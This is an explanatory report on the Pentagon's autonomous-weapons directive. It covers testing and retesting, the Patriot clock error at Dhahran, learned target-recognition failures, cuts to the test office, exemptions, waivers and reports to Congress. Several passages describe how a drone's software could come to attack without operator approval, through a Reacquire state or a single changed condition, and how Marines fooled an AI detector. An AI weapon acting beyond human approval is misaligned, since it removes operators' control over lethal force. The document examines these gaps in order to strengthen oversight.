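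The duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Designers must include appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, and must make any AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Once a weapon is fielded, the services must also have it monitored for changes, in the weapon or its surroundings, that call for new tests of its resistance to interference. The word "appropriate" gives designers some freedom. A cheap drone with a small warhead may reasonably have less protection than a large missile, but if the army buys 10,000 drones with the same weakness, the consequences could be significant.

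### Autonomy as a remedy

Supporters of onboard autonomy have a good argument, because a drone that depends on its operator until impact is useless against a target with a jammer. An army without usable drones may fire artillery instead. Onboard guidance may also be more accurate than an operator working from a frozen picture. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior military and defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A Russian drone that proved able to attack despite jamming would strengthen that view.

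The argument is much stronger for finishing an attack than for choosing a new target. Suppose the enemy jams 60 sorties like the one against the howitzer. Without onboard guidance, all 60 fail. With it, 50 drones hit their selected targets and ten lose track of theirs. If operators with a working link would have called off 3 percent of the attacks in the last half-minute, the 50 strikes include one or two that an operator would have stopped, or about 32 good strikes for each bad one.

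Now suppose the other ten drones attack whatever looks most like their targets, and one in five hits the wrong target. They add eight correct strikes and two wrong ones. On these hypothetical figures, ten drones selecting their own targets cause more wrong strikes than 50 finishing the attacks their operators began.

The real figures could be worse, because an enemy who jams a drone may well use decoys and camouflage too. The software would then operate without human supervision in the conditions most likely to fool it. If a drone selects its own targets only when jammed, the enemy also decides when human supervision ends, and can switch on a jammer where the drone is likely to make a mistake, such as beside a road full of civilian trucks.

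A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. If a jammed drone finishes its attack, that claim is true only in that a person chose the target earlier. It is false if the drone chooses a new target, even if senior officials have approved the design.

Armed forces can also improve the link instead of replacing the operator. Relay aircraft and directional antennas strengthen the operator's signal, and both sides in Ukraine fly some drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable lets the operator abort the attack until the moment of impact. It also limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so designers still have to decide what the drone does without a link. In the United States, the directive might not cover that decision, because it excludes munitions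 that an operator steers by hand, including wire-guided ones.

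## Software faults: testing before fielding and after each change

A drone's software determines what it does when its link fails. A software fault may go unnoticed for years, until a weapon meets the conditions that trigger it. Section 3 of the 2023 directive therefore requires testing before a weapon enters service and again after each change.

### Before a weapon enters service

Section 3 applies however the military buys the weapon, so a drone bought quickly needs testing as much as a missile that took 15 years to develop. It begins with verification, in which engineers check that the weapon meets its specification, and validation, in which they check that it does what its users need. A gun can meet its specification and still be useless if the specification was written with a different enemy in mind.

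The military services then have to test the weapon in two settings. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still fix them cheaply, often one component at a time. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the complete weapon as they would in war. The Department of Defense requires weapons to work against an enemy who adapts, so in a realistic trial of a radar-hunting munition, the opposing team would be free to switch off its radars, set up decoys and jam the munition's navigation. If the team uses the same three decoys every time, engineers may tune the software to reject only those three.

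Testers must also attack the weapon's computers repeatedly to check that the weapon can survive hacking, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behaviour comes from the way parts interact, not from any one part alone. Suppose 20 drones share their sightings, and each treats a target as confirmed once it has two matching reports. One drone misidentifies a tractor as a howitzer and sends the report to two others, which both forward it to a fourth. The fourth drone then treats the howitzer as confirmed, although only one drone detected anything. Each drone is working as its designers intended, so tests of a single drone would miss the problem.

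Testers cannot write a specific test for behaviour that nobody has anticipated. They can run thousands of simulated battles with random variations and look for odd results, but they will find only behaviour that the simulation can produce.

For weapons that use AI, tests must also show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Passing the robustness test means little if the design requirements are undemanding. The senior officials who review certain autonomous weapons check the capacity for reprogramming again before fielding, because engineers may need to correct unintended behaviour during a war. The directive does not specify how quickly they must be able to do this. It also leaves engineers to balance thorough testing of a correction against the need to replace the faulty version that crews are still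 using.

### Operating states and retesting

Testing continues after the first full operational trial, called initial operational test and evaluation, because engineers will keep changing the software. Testers must check that no change has weakened a critical safety feature. The directive's rules for these checks depend on two technical terms.

An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", such as searching or attacking. A state transition matrix is a table showing which states the system can move between. The matrix below is for a hypothetical drone that needs an operator's approval for every attack. Each cell gives the event that moves the drone from the state on the left to the state at the top.

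| From | To Safe | To Search | To Track | To Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Operator's command | Never | Never |
| Search | Operator's command or time limit | – | Sensor finds a match | Never |
| Track | Operator's command or time limit | Target lost | – | Operator's approval |
| Attack | Operator's command | Target lost | Never | – |

The drone can enter the Attack state only from Track, and only with approval. If it loses its target during an attack, it goes back to Search and must get approval again.

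Suppose crews complain that too many attacks fail when the target passes behind trees. The engineers add a fifth state, Reacquire. A drone that loses its target during an attack now enters Reacquire, searches for it, and resumes the attack when its sensor finds a match. The move from Track to Attack still needs approval, so the old test of that rule passes. But if the sensor matches a different vehicle, the drone can now attack that vehicle without approval by going from Attack to Reacquire and back.

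A tester who compared the old and new matrices would see the problem immediately. Adding a fifth state raises the number of possible transitions from 12 to 20, so there are only eight new cells to check. Real weapons are much harder to check. A system described by ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 possible states and more than a million possible transitions, so testers need automated tools.

Under the 2012 directive, testers had to run a regression test after any change, repeating earlier tests to confirm that what worked before still worked. The testing also had to identify new operating states and changes in the state transition matrix. The 2023 version calls for testing with "best-available DoD means and methods" to identify new states and "other relevant changes". This wording allows better methods than rerunning old tests, which would not have caught the fault in the example, but it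 also makes it harder to show that a tester has left out a required step.

Both versions require extra tests of each new or revised state, and both allow for a new operational trial of the whole weapon if the matrix changes. In 2023 the department also added the words "as directed by the DOT&E" in front of the general duty to retest. DOT&E is the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office. The services have their own duty to test changes and cannot wait for instructions, but how thoroughly they retest now depends more on that office.

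### Grading software by control and severity

Testers cannot examine all the code with equal care, so they need a way to decide which parts matter most. The directive refers them to the department's Military Standard 882E, *System Safety* (2012), which grades each software function on two scales.

One scale measures how much control software has over hardware that could hurt someone. Autonomous software, at the top of the scale, controls the hardware and leaves no chance for anyone or anything to intervene before an accident. Semi-autonomous software also controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or an operator to intervene. Redundant fault-tolerant software can issue a command, but something or someone else has to complete it, and there are independent backups for each hazard. Influential software only gives operators safety-related information. Software in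 the last category has no effect on safety.

The other scale measures how severe the worst accident could be. An accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million is catastrophic. Combining the two scales gives a criticality index, where 1 is the most critical.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
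| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design or the code. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

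These categories differ from the directive's classes of weapon, despite the similar names. Under the directive, a ship's automatic gun would be autonomous even if its crew could stop it. Under the safety standard, the gun's firing software is semi-autonomous if the crew has enough time to prevent an accident, and autonomous if it does not. Software that could kill people has an index of 1 in both categories, so engineers must read the code even if someone supervises the weapon.

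The index determines how much work engineers must do, but it does not measure how likely the software is to fail. The standard states that this probability is very hard to estimate for a single software function. Engineers can use the failure history of thousands of similar parts to estimate how often a mechanical part breaks, but newly written software has no such history.

### The clock error at Dhahran

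On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. In its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced the failure to the battery's clock.

When a Patriot radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would be at the next look. It then checked only the range gate, a limited zone around that point. If the radar found the object there, the computer confirmed the track. Otherwise, it dropped the track. The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time of each detection.

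The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one-tenth is an endless fraction, 0.000110011001100 and so on, just as one-third is in decimals. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made its value for one-tenth too small by about 0.000000095. The error grew with every count:

clock error = hours of running × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 seconds

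After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the error was about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far that error shifted the range gate for an incoming Scud.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

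After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target would fall outside the range gate, the area where the system looked for it. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so its computer checked an empty part of the sky and dropped the track.

The prediction depends on the time between two detections, so a slow clock would matter little if both times had the same error. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that the errors differed because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted Patriot to faster targets, but had not used it everywhere it was needed. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. On Skeel's account, this incomplete change made a harmless rounding error dangerous. Retesting after a change should catch this kind of fault.

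A short retest would still have missed the fault. The Army had designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft and to move every few hours, so a trial of the expected use would have ended before the shift became serious. In the directive's terms, the Army could have verified the software against its specification, but the specification no longer matched how crews were using the weapon.

The Army learned of the problem before the attack. Israeli data received on 11 February showed that the gate shifted by 20 percent of its width after eight hours of continuous running. Programmers released a correction five days later, and on 21 February the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the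 Scud struck.

Dhahran supports the case for fast reprogramming as well as thorough testing. The programmers were quick, but delivery took ten days and the warning omitted the number crews needed. It also shows why testers should look for weapons that fail to fire. The battery attacked nobody by mistake, so testers looking only for unintended engagements would have had little reason to look for this fault.

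### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers want to show that a weapon makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one trial in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of a single trial without a mistake would be 0.999, and the chance of *n* such trials in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 percent:

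0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, which is roughly three divided by the rate they want to rule out. If the weapon makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials. A programme that can afford only 60 live firings, all successful, can claim with the same confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent.

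Even an error rate of one in 1,000 may be far too high. At that rate, about 41 of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign would have led to a friendly aircraft being mislabelled as a missile. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 41,000, testers would have needed about 123,000 trials without a mistake.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand Patriot trials of an hour each would not have revealed the fault behind the Dhahran failure, because the range gate would have moved only seven metres in each. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times mostly shows that the weapon can handle that scenario. An enemy will also look for the situations the weapon handles worst.

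Strictly speaking, every software change also creates a new, untested system. If engineers update a weapon once a month, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day to reach 3,000 before the next update. In practice, they have to reuse most of the earlier evidence, arguing that the change affects only part of the system. A state transition matrix can support that argument or, as with the Reacquire state, show that it is wrong.

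Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. A computer can run 123,000 simulated flights in a few days. The directive calls for automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" when testers recheck changed software. But the results apply to the simulated world, where a radar return or a muddy tank looks the way a programmer thought it should. Testers can use live trials to check the simulation, then use the simulation to search for situations worth trying live. Engineers may learn more from one surprising failure in a simulation than from another 1,000 successes, because they can find out why it happened.

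### What learned target recognition adds

A programmer wrote the Patriot's time conversion, and another programmer could find the mistake by reading the code. But when software learns to recognise targets, engineers show it many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the software's answers match the labels. Every line of code may be correct and the weapon may still confuse a tractor with a howitzer. Code analysis, the most demanding work at index 1 of the safety standard, reveals little about such an error.

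Learned software can also fail badly when conditions differ slightly from its training. In 2021, Defense One reported an example from Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental program had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When it received images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, although it reported 90 percent confidence. An operator who relied on the confidence figure would have had no warning that the program was usually wrong.

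Enemies can create such conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system for detecting people. Engineers had trained it for six days on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human guard would probably have noticed the moving box. The trial was useful because the Marines could invent their own methods, as a realistic operational test requires.

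Learned errors are also harder to correct. Engineers usually retrain the software with additional images, but retraining can change its answers to images unrelated to the original problem. Suppose a new version corrects 300 mistakes in a set of 100,000 test images and makes 100 new ones. Its overall accuracy has improved, so a test of accuracy alone would pass it. But if all 100 new mistakes are failures to recognise ambulances that the old version recognised, the new version is more dangerous. The tester has to compare the versions image by image, and the test set must contain enough ambulances to reveal the change.

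The state transition matrix cannot reveal this problem either, because the old and new software may have the same states and transitions. Both versions move the drone from Search to Track when the sensor finds a match, but they accept different objects as matches. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) raise the broader question of whether the Pentagon's methods of buying software can keep pace with continually changing models and data.

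### Cuts to the test office

The directive gives the operational test office several jobs that matter more as software changes more often. The office oversees the standards for realistic trials, decides what data the services must collect after the first operational trial, and can order a new trial of the whole weapon. It also judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met those standards.

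In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require or that he considered redundant. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. It also reports that Hegseth's memo ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

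The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO's figures work out to about three programmes per civilian position before the staff cuts and almost four afterwards. Some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. But employees told GAO that they had received more programmes, some in fields they did not know. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) names electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. This gap is serious for autonomous weapons because a tester who does not understand jamming and spoofing can hardly judge whether a trial was realistic.

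The office also oversees few of the weapons that the Pentagon buys fastest. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual steps so that weapons reach troops sooner. Section 3 still applies to any of the other 95 or so that are autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, but the service that wants the weapon runs the tests, and no independent office has to approve the test plans. Some of the office's staff warned that the services could use fast pathways to avoid legally required testing.

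Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth in which senators call the cuts "costly and reckless". GAO is more cautious. It found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings but identified no case of this. This is little reassurance because a smaller test office is also less likely to discover one.

Hegseth has said that the Pentagon means to accept more risk when it buys weapons to reduce the risk in operations. His argument for speed has some force, because soldiers do die while they wait for working equipment, as at Dhahran, but early testing need not slow a programme down. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, an earlier GAO review compared the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly during development and collect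 user feedback throughout. GAO found these practices largely missing from the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### The October 2026 review of AI projects

The 2023 directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI". The plan contains 64 tasks, such as developing tools and procedures for building the department's ethical principles into AI projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed the department's progress. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026.

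GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, one in each of ten parts of the department. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and not all were weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's six Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

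The answers about risk are the least worrying, because teams that identified risks had at least looked for them. The four that reported none may have safer projects or may have looked less carefully. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and do not bind the projects as an instruction would, but the directive requires monitoring for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If any of the three projects is such a weapon, an official doesn't know about a mandatory safeguard that they should know about. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and their teams may not yet have planned for deployment.

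GAO surveyed only ten of the 378 projects that the Pentagon reported in February 2026, and it did not choose them at random. The survey therefore cannot show what share of all military AI projects has these problems, or how well any weapon performs.

The findings on staff are firmer. The division responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division's working council, where parts of the department discuss problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that during the gap, four parts of the department had trouble that joint discussion could have eased. One risk is that offices interpret the same guidance differently, so a target-recognition program could pass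 in one service and fail in another.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

### Code written by AI

AI can also introduce faults into weapons that contain no AI, because programmers use it to write ordinary code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, encourages this practice and sets rules for it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the result.

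Software teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. If engineers later discover that a particular model tends to write a certain kind of bug, they can use these records to find every weapon that might contain it. The records could also help investigators find errors that the tests missed. If a model misreads a distance in feet as metres and makes the same mistake in both the code and the test, the code will pass. An investigator who sees that one model wrote both will at least know to check the test.

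How well human approval works depends on how much code each person has to read. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon guide for software teams, cites research in which organisations that adopted AI coding quickly without matching oversight had more duplicated code and declining quality. A reviewer who approves 5,000 generated lines in an afternoon is much like an operator who approves every target by reflex. Even a careful reader might have missed the Patriot fault, because multiplying tenths of a second by 0.1 looks correct and the error became dangerous only after the computer had run for many hours.

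## Senior approval, exemptions and waivers

For most weapons, the Department of Defense uses its ordinary purchasing process to decide whether test evidence is good enough to build or field the weapon. For certain autonomous weapons, it adds a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding.

### The two reviews

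A military service starts the process by sending a request to the under secretary for policy. Three officials review the weapon before development and again before fielding, and all three must approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer, take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and maintenance, before fielding. The directive sets no deadline for their answer.

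| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows enough of it | The weapon, interface, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed enough of it |
| Time and area limits | The design keeps to them | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
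| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the risk | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Training and interface | No separate item | Training is adequate and the interface is clear |
| AI | Plans follow the department's AI principles | Use follows the principles |
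| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The items on non-targets, AI, monitoring and fast correction were new in 2023. The second list does not require officials to ask whether a weapon stays within its time and area limits, although those limits still apply at the second review and test results would probably reveal a drone that left its permitted area.

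The first review comes before formal development, which leaves room for a lot of earlier work. In major programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. In others, it begins after the preliminary design review. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz said that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. A service can therefore build and fly an experimental autonomous drone without senior approval. It would still need approval to use the drone in war, even as a prototype, because fielding includes any release for operational use, even under a demonstration project.

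An approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become "substantially" different, a term the directive does not define. Suppose engineers retrain a munition's target recognition every month. Each update might be minor, but the directive's baseline is the version the officials approved, so 12 small updates could together require a new review. Someone therefore has to track how much the weapon has changed since approval.

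### The working group

The 2023 directive created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the reviewers. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. On request, it also advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers might raise.

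Scharre points out that the group makes no decisions, so the test office has a seat in it but no vote on approval. The office's staff may still know more than the three officials about how the weapon performed.

Scharre says the 2012 directive left services unsure how to start a review or whom to ask. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light". Both accounts can be right, because a service that knows what the reviewers will check can design a safer weapon and can also get an autonomous weapon approved more easily.

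### The four exemptions

A weapon that falls under any of four exemptions does not need senior review, but it still needs testing, a legal review and the usual approvals.

| Exempt weapons under the 2023 directive | Change from 2012 |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant to work autonomously | Reworded: the rule on modes replaced a rule on lost communications |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and installations against time-critical or saturation attacks | Widened to networked defence, where the weapon can be somewhere else |
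| Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels deployed on operations | New |
| Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel | Essentially unchanged |

In 2012, the Department of Defense required senior approval for any semi-autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. Its 2023 policy requires approval only for autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons, which was true of the 2012 policy but not the 2023 one.

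The exemption for defending crewed platforms and installations applies to attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one. It covers only weapons that target materiel (military equipment). The 2012 version instead excluded "selecting humans as targets", which Scharre considers the same in substance. Neither wording protects people inside the equipment. Patriot and Aegis have autonomous modes, so they do not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption, but they do qualify for this one when they defend a base or a ship. Defensive weapons can still kill friendly pilots, as Patriot did in 2003.

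The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is potentially the widest. Scharre notes that it lacks the restriction to local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A service could put a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval, which it could not have done under the 2012 directive.

Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence, which could attack enemy tanks if it wandered near them. That is a generous reading of "defending", but the directive does not specify how close the enemy must be or whether the enemy must attack first.

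The exemption for weapons defending a robot is oddly broader than the one for weapons defending a crewed ship. The best reason for letting a weapon fire before anyone approves the target is that people may die during the delay. If the weapon is protecting only a robot, waiting may lead to the loss of nothing but equipment.

The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force covers weapons such as some electronic jammers. The Department of Defense gave electronic attack as an example in 2012 but removed the example in 2023. These weapons could still contribute to a death, for instance by disabling equipment that someone depends on, but they do not apply lethal force themselves.

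### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A "yes" to any of its four questions exempts the weapon from that review. The table applies the questions to a ship's close-in gun, a loitering munition whose operator selects each target, and the same munition with a mode in which it selects its own targets.

| Question | Ship's gun | Operator picks each target | Munition with an autonomous mode |
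|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of crewed platforms or installations against materiel? | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
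| Result | No senior review | No senior review | Senior review before development and before fielding |

The gun is exempt from review only if its crew can stop it soon enough for it to count as operator-supervised. The hypothetical gun that could make 20 wrong attacks before its operator stopped it might not qualify, and would then need review. A weapon that fires faster has a weaker claim to the exemption, even though speed is the reason the exemption exists.

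A munition whose operator picks each target is the simplest case for exemption. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must make sure that purchasing rules require programmes to record in writing why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this requirement, which did not exist under the 2012 directive, to a box on a form. It makes a programme consider whether its weapon is exempt, but the current directive does not require the working group to check the programme's conclusion.

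If the manufacturer adds a mode in which the munition searches a defined area for any armoured vehicle and attacks the first one it finds, the munition is autonomous in that mode, because "any armoured vehicle" is a type of target. It is an offensive weapon with an explosive warhead, so none of the other exemptions applies. It needs both reviews even if crews expect to use the mode rarely.

### Autonomous weapons restricted by doctrine

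Just Security objects that some weapons that armed forces field are capable of full autonomy but remain semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If a weapon reaches a unit with its autonomous mode installed and an order never to use it, a commander can cancel the order much faster than engineers could add the mode.

A service cannot avoid review under the 2023 directive by issuing such an order. The directive requires approval for weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", and its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon meant to work autonomously in any of its modes. The objection was stronger under the 2012 directive because it had no explicit rule on modes.

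But the flow chart is looser than the written rule. It refers to a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system", so a programme manager whose service has banned the autonomous mode could truthfully answer yes and skip the review. The directive describes the chart as an illustration that "can help determine" whether a review is necessary, so the written rule should prevail, but a busy manager may look only at the chart.

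Even the written rule depends on intention. A manufacturer might sell the munition abroad with its autonomous mode and disable that mode in the American version. The American version would still contain the code, but the Pentagon could argue that it never intended the weapon to operate autonomously.

The directive also places a duty on combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field. They must use each weapon in line with its approval and make sure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. Switching on the disabled mode or installing a new one without that approval would break this rule.

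The modification could be very small. If a drone needs an operator's approval to move from tracking to attacking, a programmer can make it autonomous by replacing that condition with "sensor finds a match". The change may take an afternoon, but it legally creates a new autonomous weapon that needs both reviews. The directive requires appropriate protection against tampering, but it does not specifically require a lock that only the approving officials can open, or a record of which mode a weapon used.

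The rule on modes also fails to cover weapons such as the radar-hunting munition, whose class depends on whether the commander has already located the radar. The software may be the same in both cases, so there may be no separate mode for a reviewer to find. If the service says it will use the munition only against located radars, doctrine and the commander's duty are the only remaining restrictions on its use.

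The written rules therefore mostly answer Just Security's objection for a weapon with a distinct autonomous mode, but not for the radar-hunting weapon. Removing every weapon of that kind from the semi-autonomous class would be impractical because it would also remove fire-and-forget missiles, which rely on procedures to keep the wrong targets out of view. Having senior officials review them all would slow the purchase of ordinary missiles.

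### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the three under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may ask for a waiver. The 2012 directive listed the requesting officials with "and", while the 2023 version uses "or". Scharre takes this to mean that they no longer all have to agree. An official whose colleagues oppose a weapon could therefore ask the deputy secretary to bypass them.

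Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole, and Scharre calls it an escape clause from the whole approval process. There is still a reasonable case for having one, because if an enemy starts jamming every drone on a front, soldiers may die while officials in Washington work through the two lists. But a rushed weapon is likely to have had less testing, so the waiver removes senior review when there may be the most problems to find.

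The waiver covers only the approval requirement and the review procedure. The rules on human judgment, interfaces, testing, and limits on time and area still apply, though no senior official has to verify that the weapon meets them. The 2012 version explicitly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception but separately requires the services to conduct legal reviews, so a waiver removes only the senior officials' check that the review is complete. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver.

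### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The closest thing to a public count of senior reviews is a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. Scharre's account of the 2012 process suggests a third possibility, that a programme might have needed a review without anyone noticing, because no step in the purchasing process made its managers ask whether it needed one.

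Officials became less open after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused, without explanation, to comment on the review of any particular weapon. In August 2023, a senior defence expert said "we have started that process" but suggested that the details were classified. This is evidence that the department had begun to use the new procedure, but not that it had approved anything. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in December 2024 officials were still saying little about the outcomes.

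More recently, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, this rules out AI weapons that choose their own targets, but not older automatic weapons such as Phalanx, which may not count as AI. It also does not cover what the department has approved for development. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and of no direct official denial that it had.

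None of these statements gives the number of weapons reviewed, approved, rejected or waived since 2019.

### Reports to Congress

Congress has used three annual defence policy laws to demand more information. The Congressional Research Service lists all three.

| Law | What the defence committees must receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, Section 251 | A description of any change to the directive and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change |
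| Fiscal year 2025, Section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | 31 December 2025, then annually through 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026, Section 1061 | Written notice of any waiver | 30 days after the waiver |

The annual report should cover most of what officials have avoided discussing in public. According to AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the report must list, with dates, the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved, has not approved, has excused from review or is still reviewing. But the defense secretary decides which past periods the first report covers and can put material in a classified annex, so the committees may learn the numbers without the public seeing them.

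The waiver law is stricter about what officials must explain. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, requires each waiver notice to give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it too can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

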